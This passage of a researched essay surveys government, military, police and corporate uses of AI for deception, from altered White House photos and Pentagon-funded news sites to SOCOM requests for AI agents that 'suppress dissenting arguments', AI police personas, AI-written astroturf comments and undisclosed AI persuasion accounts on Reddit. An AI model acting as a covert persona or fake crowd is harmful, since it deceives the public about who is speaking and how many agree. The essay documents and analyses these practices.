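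Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant who generally praised the White House's social media team, came closest to explaining how the image was meant to work. He said that people who are "terminally online" will instantly recognise it as a meme. Grandparents may not, but because it looks real they will ask their children or grandchildren about it, and a fierce reaction helps it spread. This explanation largely concedes the charge of deception, because Henry expects some of the audience to mistake the image for a photograph and counts their confusion as publicity.

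Calling the image a meme doesn't make the edit obvious. Dorr did so only after the image was posted, in a reply from a different account that many people who saw the picture will never have seen. The image would probably fail the European Commission's test for satire, which is that it be evident to the people exposed to it, though European law doesn't bind the White House. Nobody has measured how many viewers the picture fooled. The complaints on X show that many were not fooled, but people who notice an edit are also the most likely to comment on it.

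The researchers' other objections concern trust. Farid said that the White House was making it harder for the public to believe anything it shares. Michael Spikes, who studies news literacy at Northwestern University, said that an altered image from a credible source "crystallizes an idea of what's happening, instead of showing what is actually happening". Ramesh Srinivasan of the University of California, Los Angeles, worried that other officials would take the practice as permission to post unlabelled synthetic content. One arrest photograph can't confirm these predictions.

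However, the White House sometimes needs people to believe what it says about images. In September 2026, pictures of Trump kissing an aide, Natalie Harp, drew millions of views. "This is clearly a fake photo," the White House told the Washington Post, and blamed Democrats. Nover and Waldvogel (2026), in *Images of Trump kissing Natalie Harp went viral. They're AI-generated fakes*, confirmed that the pictures were AI-made but found no clear origin. The White House had no evident basis for blaming Democrats.

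Two months earlier, a Fox News reporter had asked Trump about images of what appeared to be American missile fragments at a bombed Iranian school. Trump accepted that a mistake was possible, then added that the images might be AI-generated. *All the Times Trump Has Falsely Claimed Something Is AI* (Novak, 2026) reports that there was no evidence they were. Scholars use the term *liar's dividend* for the advantage gained by dismissing authentic evidence as fake. A government that posts realistic fakes may make this excuse more plausible by showing its citizens how convincing fakes can be.

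### A salute, a column and an eagle

Trump welcomed the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at Joint Base Andrews in Maryland on 23 September 2026. Live footage shows Trump wincing as a military jet passes overhead. The next day, he posted a picture of the moment on Truth Social with the words "Only Trump". In the picture, he stands upright and salutes without wincing, and his left glove is missing. The Daily Beast's *Trump Makes Baffling Edit to His Big Moment* compared the picture with the footage, in which he wears both gloves throughout the salute.

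Madsen (2026), in *Trump delte manipuleret billede*, found further differences in the aircraft, the background and Xi's appearance. According to Artuch (2026), in *Trump vuelve a publicar una imagen falsa editada con IA*, the Spanish public broadcaster's fact-checking team concluded that someone had manipulated the image with AI. It is not known who did it. The changes suggest that someone asked an AI tool to improve Trump's expression and the tool also redrew much of the scene, since few people would have a reason to alter the plane.

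An edit like this can distort a record beyond its apparent purpose, as the woman behind Trump shows. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump posts AI generated image showing altered Xi Jinping arrival scene* reports that the edit seems to have erased both presidents' wives and left only Natalie Harp. Madsen reports that the woman is Monica Crowley, the US chief of protocol, with a different face and clothes. The Daily Beast adds that Trump chose one of the few photographs in which neither wife was visible. The explanation from Madsen and the Daily Beast is more convincing because it matches the original pictures. If they are right, the software changed a real official's face so much that a newspaper mistook her for someone else.

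In October, Trump posted a before-and-after comparison of a White House column in a set of photographs about public restoration work at the building. Reddit users noticed that the "restored" column had a different number of steps on each side and that neither number matched the "before" picture. Google's detection tool returned "made or edited with OpenAI". *Trump posts AI-edited photo to brag about White House restoration work* (2026), gen-ai.news' summary of reporting by The Verge, also notes that the two pictures have suspiciously similar camera angles. After the contradictory SynthID results in January, the tool's answer alone would be weak evidence, but the mismatched steps are hard to explain without AI editing.

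Workers may well have restored the column, in which case the picture misrepresents only how the column looks. If they hadn't finished, it shows work that nobody had done, much like the picture of the cleaned-up site in Ceres, California. Citizens can't inspect most of the White House, so they rely more on the picture than Ceres residents did on theirs.

Both images came from Trump's Truth Social account, which *Trump se chlubil restaurátorskou prací na Bílém domě, nejvíce odpracovala umělá inteligence* (Vlasák, 2026) describes as the president's official one. In June the White House's X account had posted a picture of a golden eagle on the Truman Balcony, captioned "A Golden Gift to the White House". *Metadata reveals Trump post about 'golden gift' to US* (Henderson, 2026) reports that metadata, the information stored inside an image file, showed the picture was AI-generated. The picture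 could be read as an honest illustration of a plan, since architects publish pictures of things they have yet to build. Adding the word "planned" or "proposed" would have made that reading clear.

### Video generators at the Department of Homeland Security

None of these cases shows what software the government had officially bought, but the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees ICE, has published some of that information in an inventory of its AI uses. O'Donnell (2026) reported in *DHS is using Google and Adobe AI to make videos* (MIT Technology Review) that the inventory lists Google's Veo 3 video generator and Adobe Firefly for editing images, videos and other public affairs material. The department estimated that it had between 100 and 1,000 licences for such tools.

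The inventory is good evidence that the department bought the tools and meant to use them, but poor evidence that it deceived anyone. The department had been posting many videos in support of mass deportation, some of which looked AI-made, but the inventory doesn't link the tools to any particular video. O'Donnell points out that outsiders can't verify which company's software produced a given item, or whether AI produced it at all, partly because watermarks don't always survive uploading. An office can also use the same licence to remove background noise from a safety announcement. In the Levy Armstrong case, the department's secretary posted the genuine photograph.

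### Cloned and invented spokespeople

In a milder case of deception, New York's city government sent residents automated calls in 2023 that used an AI clone of Mayor Eric Adams's voice. The calls were about city jobs and events, in languages Adams doesn't speak, including Mandarin, Yiddish and Haitian Creole. The city didn't disclose the cloning in the calls, although Adams talked about it openly to reporters that October. He defended it as a way to reach New Yorkers in languages they understand, and said that people stopped him in the street to say they hadn't known he spoke Mandarin.

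That anecdote shows that the calls misled people. Albert Fox Cahn, of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, called them deeply unethical. The information about jobs was real, though, and Adams endorsed it. Listeners were wrong about a flattering detail about the mayor, which could help him at the next election in a city with large immigrant communities. A sentence at the start of each call would have corrected the mistake without making the message less useful.

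In May 2024, Ukraine's foreign ministry introduced Victoria Shi, a spokesperson who reads statements on consular matters, and disclosed from the beginning that the figure was AI-generated. Its face and voice came from Rosalie Nombre, a Ukrainian singer who had agreed to take part. The ministry said that people would write and check the statements. It also added a QR code to each video that linked to the text on the ministry's website, so that viewers could tell real statements from imitations.

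In early 2023, the Venezuelan state broadcaster VTV showed clips from an apparent English-language news channel called House of News, whose presenters said that reports of the country's economic ruin were exaggerated. House of News was not a real news organisation, and its presenters were stock avatars from Synthesia, a London company that sells AI video. El País reported the case that February, and Freedom House, an American group that monitors political rights, included it in *Freedom on the Net 2023*. It is less certain who commissioned the clips than who broadcast them. To VTV's viewers, they looked like favourable coverage from independent foreign journalists, which is more useful to a government than praise from its own announcers.

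These cases differ in whether the audience knew what was artificial and, if it didn't, in how much the resulting mistake mattered. Neither depends on the amount of AI used, since Victoria Shi is entirely synthetic and most of the Levy Armstrong photograph was real. Adams's listeners were wrong about his language skills. VTV's viewers were wrong about whether anyone outside the government shared its view of the economy, and people who believed the White House picture were wrong about how a criminal defendant had behaved.

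### The rule against covert propaganda

The United States has an older rule against one of these practices. Congress regularly forbids federal agencies to spend public money on "publicity or propaganda" that it hasn't authorised. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, interprets this as a ban on agency self-aggrandisement, purely partisan material and covert propaganda.

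In May 2004, the GAO applied the ban to videos about a new law that added prescription drug coverage to Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans. The Department of Health and Human Services had sent television stations ready-to-air news stories, which some ran unchanged. One ended with a hired narrator saying, "In Washington, I'm Karen Ryan reporting." The department argued that such videos were standard practice in public relations and that the stations knew where they came from. The GAO replied that viewers didn't know, and held that the stories were covert propaganda because they concealed the department's role from them.

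The GAO reached the same conclusion in January 2005 about anti-drug stories from the Office of National Drug Control Policy, and in February it warned all agencies about prepackaged news. The Justice Department argued that the ban didn't cover purely informational material, even if its source was hidden, and the White House told agencies to follow that view. Congress then required prepackaged news stories paid for under that year's appropriations to carry a clear notice of the government's role.

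If an American federal agency made something like House of News, it would very likely fail the GAO's test, since Karen Ryan's report used the same deception with a human narrator. In 2015, the GAO extended the test to social media. The Environmental Protection Agency had written a message supporting its clean water rule and arranged for supporters' accounts to post it. The GAO ruled this covert propaganda because the supporters knew the agency had written the message but their followers couldn't tell.

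The altered photograph of Levy Armstrong passes that test because the White House posted it on its own account. The covert-propaganda rule concerns hidden sources and doesn't require openly official material to be accurate. In March 2004, the GAO had reviewed a flyer and advertisements about the same Medicare law and found notable omissions and weaknesses, but no violation of the ban.

The other two prohibitions are only slightly more useful here. A critic could call the column picture self-aggrandisement or the arrest picture partisan, but the GAO has read both categories narrowly and gives agencies wide room to defend their policies. The ban also applies only to public spending, and it would be hard to show that public money was spent on the Xi photograph while nobody knows who altered it.

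The disclosure rule works well for opinions, because a viewer who learns that the government wrote a glowing report on its own Medicare law can discount the praise. It works less well for a photograph of an arrest, because the government was there and the viewer wasn't, so learning that the picture is official gives the viewer a reason to believe it.

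## Militaries, intelligence agencies and police

Armed forces, intelligence agencies and police often conceal their part in what they publish and say little when reporters ask, whereas the White House posted its altered photograph from its own account. The public evidence comes mostly from researchers who trace accounts and websites, from procurement papers and from leaks. Researchers can establish what someone did without identifying them, and a procurement paper can prove what an agency wanted without showing what it did.

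### Unheard Voice

In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, removed two overlapping sets of accounts and gave part of the data to outside researchers. *Unheard Voice*, a joint study by the social network analysis company Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, identified a series of covert influence operations, which are coordinated attempts to shape opinion that hide who is behind them. The accounts had promoted pro-Western views in the Middle East and Central Asia for almost five years.

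Some of the accounts used invented people, whose faces the operators made with a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, one program produces fake images and a second tries to tell them from real ones, until the fakes become hard to spot. Unlike a stolen photograph, a generated face cannot be traced to an original with an image search. Graphika found that the operators often pasted the face onto a picture of a model's body and added an unrelated background, a technique its analysts had not seen in an influence operation before.

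The posts reached few people. Most got no more than a handful of likes or retweets, and only 19 per cent of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers, according to a summary by Mimikama, an Austrian fact-checking site. The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data openly declared a link to the US military. These figures measure reach rather than persuasion, but such a small audience limits how many people the posts could have persuaded.

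The researchers did not name a culprit. In November 2022, Meta reported links to "individuals associated with the US military". That is strong evidence, since Meta can see login and registration data that outsiders can't, but it leaves open whether soldiers or contractors ran the accounts and who approved them. The Pentagon's reaction supports Meta's finding. Renée DiResta (2026), a co-author of *Unheard Voice*, recounts in *Fewer Bots, More Ads* a Washington Post report that Colin Kahl, then the Pentagon's policy chief, had told military commands to review their online influence work. Officials worried that fake personas could damage American credibility even when the information was true.

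### News sites that buy their readers

The Pentagon seems to have changed its methods since then. The Intercept's *These Middle Eastern News Sites Are Actually U.S. Government Propaganda Operations* (2026) identified two sites, Al-Fassel in Arabic and Pishtaz News in Farsi, that favoured the American side throughout the 2026 war with Iran. Both look like independent newsrooms. Their "About" pages disclose that the publisher is "publicly funded from the budget of the United States Government", but their Instagram accounts do not.

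Al-Fassel also used AI. In January 2026, its YouTube channel carried a news summary presented by a man who almost never blinked. Two specialists told The Intercept that he was probably AI-generated. An earlier video, which had nearly 1.7 million views, ended with an AI-generated picture of a futuristic city and captions promising billions in investment for Gaza.

DiResta traced five more sites with the same code. General Dynamics Information Technology, the contractor that ran the military's first foreign-language news sites in 2008, was buying Google ads for all seven sites and for another that openly names US Central Command (CENTCOM) as its sponsor. The American government certainly funds the seven sites, because they disclose it. CENTCOM's control of Al-Fassel and Pishtaz is likely but unproven, and neither CENTCOM nor the Defense Department answered The Intercept's questions.

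The new network reached far more people than the old one. Posts from the sites' main X accounts drew more than 67 million views, including 56 million for the Spanish-language account of Entorno Diario, a now-closed site for Latin America. Its English account posted similar material but got only 2,426 views in total. DiResta attributes the difference to paid promotion of the Spanish posts, but X has no full advertising archive that could confirm this.

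Most of what Entorno Diario published was accurate. DiResta checked 42 of its promoted articles with the help of two language models and found one major factual error, a confusion between two drug cartels. The slant came from what the site chose to report. About 70 per cent of the recovered articles mentioned China, and none seemed to show its role in the region favourably. Some readers grew suspicious and asked Grok, X's chatbot, to check particular claims. Checking claims that are true can't reveal that a site is hiding who is behind it, and none of the Grok replies DiResta reviewed mentioned who paid for the site.

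Defenders of such sites say that they disclose their funding. Roy Revie, a researcher at the University of Bath, answered in 2015 that most readers never open an "About" page, so the military can claim to be transparent while leaving readers to discover the source. His reply is persuasive, because a disclosure that an agency can expect most readers to miss does little to correct their belief that they are reading independent journalism.

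La Tilde, a newer site for Latin America, uses AI much more. It mixes personal finance tips with praise for the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Is Running an AI Propaganda Mill Targeting Latin America* (2026) found image files named after the prompts that produced them and a promotional video showing a newspaper with a gibberish headline. An AI-text detector also flagged several articles, though that is weaker evidence.

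La Tilde acknowledges American government funding in the same words as Al-Fassel. The only source for who runs it is an unnamed defence official, who pointed to Special Operations Command South. That command's spokesman replied with the text of the site's "About" page and declined to say more. US Southern Command, which coordinates American forces in the region, denied funding or operating the site.

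Iran's supporters also used AI during the war, often more openly. McNeil (2026), in *AI-savvy pro-Iran groups troll America with Lego Movie-style propaganda videos*, describes animations from a pro-Iran studio. One shows a man grilling four American aircraft over a campfire like a kebab, which is obviously not real footage. A pro-Iran studio also isn't necessarily part of the Iranian state, so its videos are poor evidence of what Iran's government does.

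### What Special Operations Command asked for

US Special Operations Command (SOCOM), which oversees America's commando forces, asked industry for deepfake technology in a document dated February 2023. The Intercept's *U.S. SOCOM Procurement Document Announcing Desire to Utilize Deepfakes* (2023) reproduces the unclassified request. Under "Military Information Support Operations", the military's term for its influence work, SOCOM sought technology for "influence operations, digital deception, communication disruption, and disinformation campaigns". It wanted "a next generation of 'deep fake'" for sending messages through unconventional channels, and a way to take over internet-connected household devices and learn from them which messages local people might accept.

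In a 76-page wish list obtained by The Intercept (2024), the US Joint Special Operations Command described online personas that would look like unique individuals but match no real person. Each would have several facial expressions, photographs good enough for identity documents, and "selfie video" with matching fake backgrounds. Social media companies' software was supposed to be unable to detect the video as fake. The stated purpose was to gather information from public forums, which is closer to undercover work than to propaganda, though the same persona could be used for both.

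By 2025 SOCOM wanted software that could run much of an influence campaign itself. The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) describes a request for AI agents, language models that carry out tasks with little supervision, to read online discussion, respond to posts and "suppress dissenting arguments". The software would also look up people who tried to discredit the command's messages and use what it learned to write messages aimed at them. Planners would rehearse campaigns on simulations of individuals and whole societies.

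SOCOM spokesman Dan Lessard said that the military requires human oversight of its AI and that the operations comply with American law and do not target the American public. He did not dispute the document.

The authorship of these papers is about as certain as evidence in this field gets, but they don't prove that SOCOM bought or used any of the technology. The 2025 list covers what the command hopes to buy within five to seven years. Any purchase could also differ from the list, since ordinary commercial models can write persona posts and some AI companies make exceptions to their rules for government customers.

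### PRISONBREAK and the bombing of Evin Prison

On 23 June 2025, during a 12-day war, Israeli aircraft bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. Human Rights Watch reported that the strikes took place between 11:17 a.m. and 12:18 p.m. At 12:05, an account on X posted a video that appeared to show an explosion at the prison entrance. International news outlets republished it before BBC Persian identified it as fake.

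In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) traced the video to a network of more than 50 fake accounts that they call PRISONBREAK. They work with the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that investigates digital spying and propaganda. Other accounts in the network claimed to have heard the blasts. From 12:36, they urged people in Tehran to go to the prison and free the inmates, and said the area was safe. Most of these posts got almost no response, but one with a second, professionally edited video had 46,000 views.

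The network used AI throughout the war and after it. It posted footage of unrest at cash machines in which one body blurs out of shape. It also used AI to make three Iranian singers, who had all gone to prison for supporting the protests of 2022 and 2023, appear to perform a protest anthem rewritten to call directly for revolution. The network posted simpler fakes too, including a screenshot of a BBC Persian article that the BBC never published. It sometimes combined false events, false speakers and a false crowd of angry citizens in the same post.

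The evidence that one team ran the accounts is very strong. The accounts date from 2023, but 99.5 per cent of their posts came after the start of January 2025. About half had registered with the same unusual email domain, and the posting times matched working hours in the Middle East.

It is less certain who employed the team. Fittarelli and colleagues rated an Israeli agency or its contractor as highly likely, the American government as medium-high and any other government as unlikely, but said they couldn't attribute the network conclusively. Their main argument for Israeli involvement is that the video appeared while bombs were reportedly still falling, and few people outside the Israeli government would have known about the strike in advance.

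That argument is good but not decisive. The video appeared 48 minutes after the first strike, and an AI tool can animate a photograph of a gate in much less time. The researchers concede that a professional team might have managed without warning. However, a second account, probably linked to the network, posted its own AI video of the prison on fire only four minutes later, which makes improvisation harder to believe. The researchers also cite a repost of the first video by Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, but this adds little because newsrooms with no link to the network also thought the video was real. Israeli involvement is probable, but much less certain than American involvement in the sites that were admitted.

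### STOIC and its reported client

Investigators can also be confident about which contractor ran a campaign but unsure who hired it. OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024) describes how STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, used OpenAI's models to write articles and comments, many of them about the war in Gaza, which fake accounts then posted. Meta removed more than 500 Facebook accounts from the same campaign. Some had posed as Jewish students, African Americans and concerned citizens, and real users often replied that the comments were propaganda.

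STOIC's role is well established because OpenAI and Meta each identified it from their own records. In June 2024, the New York Times, citing Israeli officials and documents, reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned the campaign and allocated about $2 million to it. The campaign's accounts had pressed American lawmakers, many of them Black Democrats, to support Israel. The ministry denied involvement and any connection with STOIC. The reporting makes the ministry's role probable, but it is less certain than STOIC's because OpenAI and Meta could see only who used their services, not who paid for the campaign.

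### Police personas

Police have long used false identities, and American courts generally allow it. Massive Blue, a New York company, offers to automate the work with Overwatch, a product that creates AI personas to talk to people by text message and on social media. 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops*, which draws on dozens of public records requests, reports that police departments near the Mexican border were paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for it. The intended targets included suspected traffickers, but also "college protesters" and "radicalized" activists.

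Pinal County, Arizona, bought round-the-clock monitoring and up to 50 personas from Massive Blue. Liberty Nation, an opinion site summarising *Wired*'s article, puts the contract at $360,000. A deputy sheriff told a public hearing that explaining the product would "tip our hand to the bad guys". Mike McGraw, a co-founder of the company, also said that disclosure could endanger investigations and trafficking victims. Criminal Legal News reports that the company would not say which departments use Overwatch or how many arrests it had contributed to.

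As of summer 2024, the product had apparently led to no known arrests. The contracts and presentations are strong evidence of what police bought, but the lack of known arrests is weaker evidence that the product fails, since investigations can take years and a persona may collect intelligence that never reaches a court. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking any successes, and county officials still have to decide whether to keep paying.

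The defence based on victims fits trafficking much better than protest. An undercover officer can help to prove a trafficker's crime, but a student protester may not have committed one. Police have already deceived protesters without AI. The Marshall Project (2025) describes a Facebook account that police in Memphis, Tennessee, ran for a fictional protester called "Bob Smith" to connect with activists. In 2018 a federal judge found that the department had broken a 1978 court agreement against political surveillance. Most cities have no such agreement, and software lets a small department run dozens of such accounts at once.

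### Ruses and perfidy

The law of war permits a good deal of deception. Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, allows *ruses* but prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by *perfidy*. A ruse misleads an enemy or induces him to act recklessly without breaking any rule of armed conflict. Traditional examples are camouflage, decoys and misinformation. Perfidy means inviting an enemy to believe that the law protects him, or obliges him to protect someone else, with the intention of betraying that belief. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified Protocol I, but the ban on killing or wounding by treachery is older and binds all states.

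The test is therefore what the enemy falsely believes, whether or not AI produced the lie. Faking a video of an enemy general ordering a brigade to the wrong valley is a ruse, since the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations, lists bogus enemy orders among its examples. An army commits perfidy if it fakes a video call from a Red Cross delegate to invite enemy officers to a meeting and then ambushes them there. The manual gives the same example with an email instead of a video call.

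In March 2022, a deepfake showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. Most observers believe Russia made it. As a fake order, it looks like a lawful ruse. But if Russian troops had used it to lure Ukrainian soldiers into surrendering and then shot them, they would have betrayed the protection that the law promises to people who surrender.

PRISONBREAK raises a different problem because it addressed civilians. Protocol I also requires "constant care" to spare civilians during military operations. Whether a post on X counts as part of a military operation is debatable, but telling people to walk to a prison 18 minutes after an air strike is hard to reconcile with that duty.

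### Seven questions before a government uses a deepfake

A government's use of a deepfake can be lawful and still unwise. *Government Use of Deepfakes*, by Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian, sets out tests for democracies considering one. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published it in March 2024. The three put five invented scenarios to six people with military, intelligence, legal, policy or technology experience. They generally advise against using deepfakes, with rare exceptions, because discovery is likely to reduce a democratic government's credibility. They list seven factors that officials should weigh. The Evin Prison video is a useful case to try these on, assuming for the purpose that an Israeli agency made it.

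| Factor | What officials should ask | The Evin Prison video |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Will it work, and would an honest method work as well? | It fooled newsrooms, but the crowds did not come |
| Audience | Can it stay within a small group? | No; it was public from the start |
| Harms | Could innocent civilians suffer? | Yes; later posts sent people towards a bombed site |
| Law | Does it comply with international law? | Probably not perfidy, but doubtful on care for civilians |
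| Target | Does it portray a president or other prominent figure? | No; it shows a building |
| Goal | Does it answer an immediate threat or another deepfake? | Apparently neither; the network wanted an uprising |
| Traceability | Could anyone trace it, and what would follow? | Citizen Lab named Israel as the likeliest source within four months |

The video does well only on the choice of target. Its makers could also have defended it by saying that the bombing was real. Some interviewees accepted a synthetic image of a real event that nobody could safely film, such as a mass grave. But genuine footage of the aftermath at Evin appeared on X a minute after the fake.

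Byman and colleagues also propose a *deepfake equities process* to make sure someone asks these questions. An agency that wanted to use a deepfake would present its case to a White House commission, including the likely damage at home and among allies if the deepfake were exposed. A senior director of the National Security Council would chair the commission. Its members would come from the Departments of Defense, Justice, State and the Treasury and from the office of the Director of National Intelligence, with a security-cleared member of civil society to represent the public. The commission would start from a presumption against use, and the president would have to approve any exception, though he could delegate that power to the defence secretary during an ongoing war.

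Not all the interviewees wanted that much supervision. A former White House lawyer thought that once the president had approved the wider covert action, the CIA alone should decide whether to use a deepfake. In other ways the proposal provides too little supervision, since the commission has no member from Congress and a president who wanted a deepfake would have the final say. Its main benefit would be that a diplomat and a member of the public were consulted before an operation, as SOCOM's wish lists mention neither.

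### Deception in war and credibility at home

War has always involved lying to the enemy, and a lie that sends an army to the wrong place can save lives on both sides. One scenario in the think tank's paper concerns a leader planning genocide. A fake circulated only among his commanders might persuade them to leave an area unguarded while the threatened people escaped. If no troops were coming to help, a government that refused to deceive him would protect its reputation, but those people would die. Andrew Lohn, a former National Security Council official, told The Intercept that he would not worry much if foreign soldiers wrongly expected a raid by helicopter on Wednesday instead of by boat on Tuesday.

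William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, defends a broader use. He argues that China and Russia already run influence campaigns with AI, and that countering them probably requires AI on the same scale. This argument is less convincing. Governments do need to respond quickly, but they can answer false stories quickly under their own names. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, added that a tool bought for defence works equally well for attack.

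The objection to all of these arguments is that secret operations get exposed. A retired American officer told Daniel Byman and colleagues that nobody can confine a deepfake to its intended audience. Another interviewee imagined a newspaper revealing, months later, how the United States had fooled Vladimir Putin, leading other governments to doubt genuine American evidence. Byman, the paper's lead author, told The Intercept that he also worried about Americans' trust in their own government. Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, had similarly told The Intercept (2023) that deepfakes cast doubt on all information, "whether real or synthetic".

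Nobody has measured how much the exposed operations reduced trust, so this reply also rests on judgement. But the harm can go beyond reputation. Reuters revealed in 2024 that the Pentagon had secretly used fake accounts during the Covid pandemic to tell people in Asia that a Chinese vaccine was worthless. The World Health Organization considered that vaccine safe and effective, so the campaign put civilians at risk if it led them to refuse it.

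The case for deception is therefore strongest for a fake that only enemy commanders see, and much weaker for most of what researchers have found, which was aimed at ordinary people in Central Asia, Latin America, Iran and the United States. Credibility also has military value. In February 2022, three weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, American officials warned that Russia planned to film a staged attack as an excuse for the invasion. When a reporter asked for proof, the State Department's spokesman could offer only the government's word.

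## Companies, consultancies and universities

Companies, consultancies and universities that use AI to mislead people mostly mislead them about who is speaking or how many people agree. Regulators, politicians and shoppers all take other people's opinions as a guide and often do little more than count them, so a company can mislead them by inflating the count, without making up an event.

### Twenty thousand comments on gas heaters

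On 6 June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for about 17 million people in Southern California, voted 7 to 5 to reject two rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set sales targets for electric ones. The district had estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. The board usually receives fewer than ten public comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 opposing these rules, according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by Government Technology.

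Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran the campaign through CiviClick, a Washington firm that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Klink is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra. Sempra's subsidiary, the Southern California Gas Company, publicly opposed the rules. That connection doesn't prove Sempra paid for the comments, and Klink didn't answer the newspaper's questions about who did.

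The district's staff contacted 172 of the people named as senders. Five replied, according to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* Two confirmed they had sent a letter, and three knew nothing about theirs. A Sierra Club campaigner reached four more people, who all said they had sent nothing, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a reprint from Fast Company. The Sierra Club supported the rules, so its check deserves a little more caution than the district's.

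Five replies, three of them denials, are too few to support an estimate. Even if the five people were a random sample, the true share of unauthorised comments could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. They probably weren't random, since someone who has just learned of a forged letter has more reason to reply than someone who remembers writing one. Even if all 167 people who didn't reply had sent their comments, the three denials would imply roughly 350 unauthorised comments among the 20,000, assuming the 172 were typical. Some people who denied sending a comment may also have clicked a button and forgotten about it.

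Staff also found that several messages from a single CiviClick address appeared to be from different people. One email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written.

The evidence that AI wrote the comments is weaker than the headlines suggest. The Los Angeles Times said it wasn't clear how the campaign had used AI. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, later told Takemura that the company hadn't used AI tools in this campaign, though it offers them to clients. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* notes that the district never concluded that the comments were AI-generated. The doubt had largely disappeared by June 2026, when a coalition of California cities and counties told legislators in a letter that a consultant had used AI tools to generate the emails. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer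 Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) quotes the letter without correcting it.

Fake comments don't require generative AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on its internet rules, and investigators later found that about 18 million were fake, including millions from one college student.

### The defence that the supporters are real

Klink argues that the campaign found genuine opponents and made it easier for them to speak. In Campaigns and Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, a sponsored article from August 2025, Klink said the aim was "real emails from real voters". Clevinger added that CiviClick had contacted more than half a million people. If so, 20,000 messages would need a response rate of about 4 per cent, or less if some people wrote in both rounds of the campaign. That is plausible for a list of people who had supported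 causes before. CiviClick also denies sending any email without consent.

A resident who opposes a rule, asks software to draft a letter, reads it and sends it has not deceived anyone about who is speaking. Such help matters most to people who otherwise find it hard to take part, including some people with disabilities, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection points out. But this defence fails for anyone who never agreed to send a letter, and the seven denials suggest that there were at least some such people.

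It is also incomplete for the people who did agree. Clevinger boasted that the firm sent "personalized 1-to-1 messages" where most platforms push form letters. Like the reworded posts known as AIPasta, personalised letters hide the organisation behind them, whether or not AI wrote them. Officials may mistake one well-funded campaign for thousands of people who each decided to write. Klink did take credit publicly, but two months after the vote.

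It is uncertain whether the emails changed the result. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink and Clevinger agree, but they were advertising their services. Almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, by Klink's count, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge the rules in court.

The case led California to pass an act in September 2026 that forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a person has contacted a government agency, but allows people to use AI for their own letters. GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) has the text. That distinction is sensible, but a forged letter does the same damage whether a person or a machine wrote it, and if Clevinger is telling the truth about the software, the ban wouldn't have covered the original campaign.

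### Comm&Sense and the Philippine comments

AI's role is much clearer in the case of Comm&Sense, a marketing company in Makati, the Philippines, because OpenAI could see what the users asked its models to do. OpenAI's *Operation “High Five”* (2025) describes how ChatGPT accounts connected to the company supported President Ferdinand "Bongbong" Marcos and criticised Vice President Sara Duterte, his former ally.

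The users first had ChatGPT analyse social media posts about political events and suggest themes for replies. They then asked for large batches of comments on each theme, usually ten words or fewer, in English and in Taglish, a mixture of Tagalog and English. The operation ran five TikTok channels, which all posted the same videos with different captions. Dozens of other accounts posted the comments under the videos. On Facebook, accounts posted the comments under stories from mainstream news outlets. The users also had ChatGPT write sales pitches for the campaign.

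This was a very simple false crowd. The operation posted at least thousands of comments, but most of those OpenAI found had no likes, replies or shares, and none had ten or more. This suggests that few people found the comments worth answering, but it doesn't rule out an effect, because readers could have noticed the number of friendly comments without responding.

The company's clients may have been a second audience. One of the pitches promoted the five channels, and the users also had ChatGPT prepare statistical analyses of the operation. Comments from the operation's own accounts would make those channels look busier than they were. OpenAI doesn't accuse the company of cheating a client, but it warns that the engagement figures should be read cautiously. A similar incentive exists in California, where Klink said that CiviClick had guaranteed results and met its targets early. A firm that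 sells a set number of messages is under pressure to deliver them, and its clients have little reason to ask how many of the senders care.

OpenAI didn't name a client. The content shows who stood to benefit, but it doesn't prove that Marcos's office commissioned the campaign, since a supporter, a party or the firm itself could have paid for it. It was also unclear who had paid the Israeli firm STOIC until journalists found documents about its funding. Comm&Sense had not answered a request for comment when the Inquirer published *OpenAI bans PH users behind pro-gov’t drive*. OpenAI believed that the same users tried several times to come back after it banned their accounts.

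### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich used some of the same methods as campaigns and companies. From November 2024 to March 2025, they ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to commenters who change their view.

The researchers used several commercial and open models. For each post, the system produced sixteen possible replies, and a language model chose among them. In one version of the experiment, another model first read the user's posting history and guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the prompt for this step, in which the researchers falsely stated that the users had given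 informed consent.

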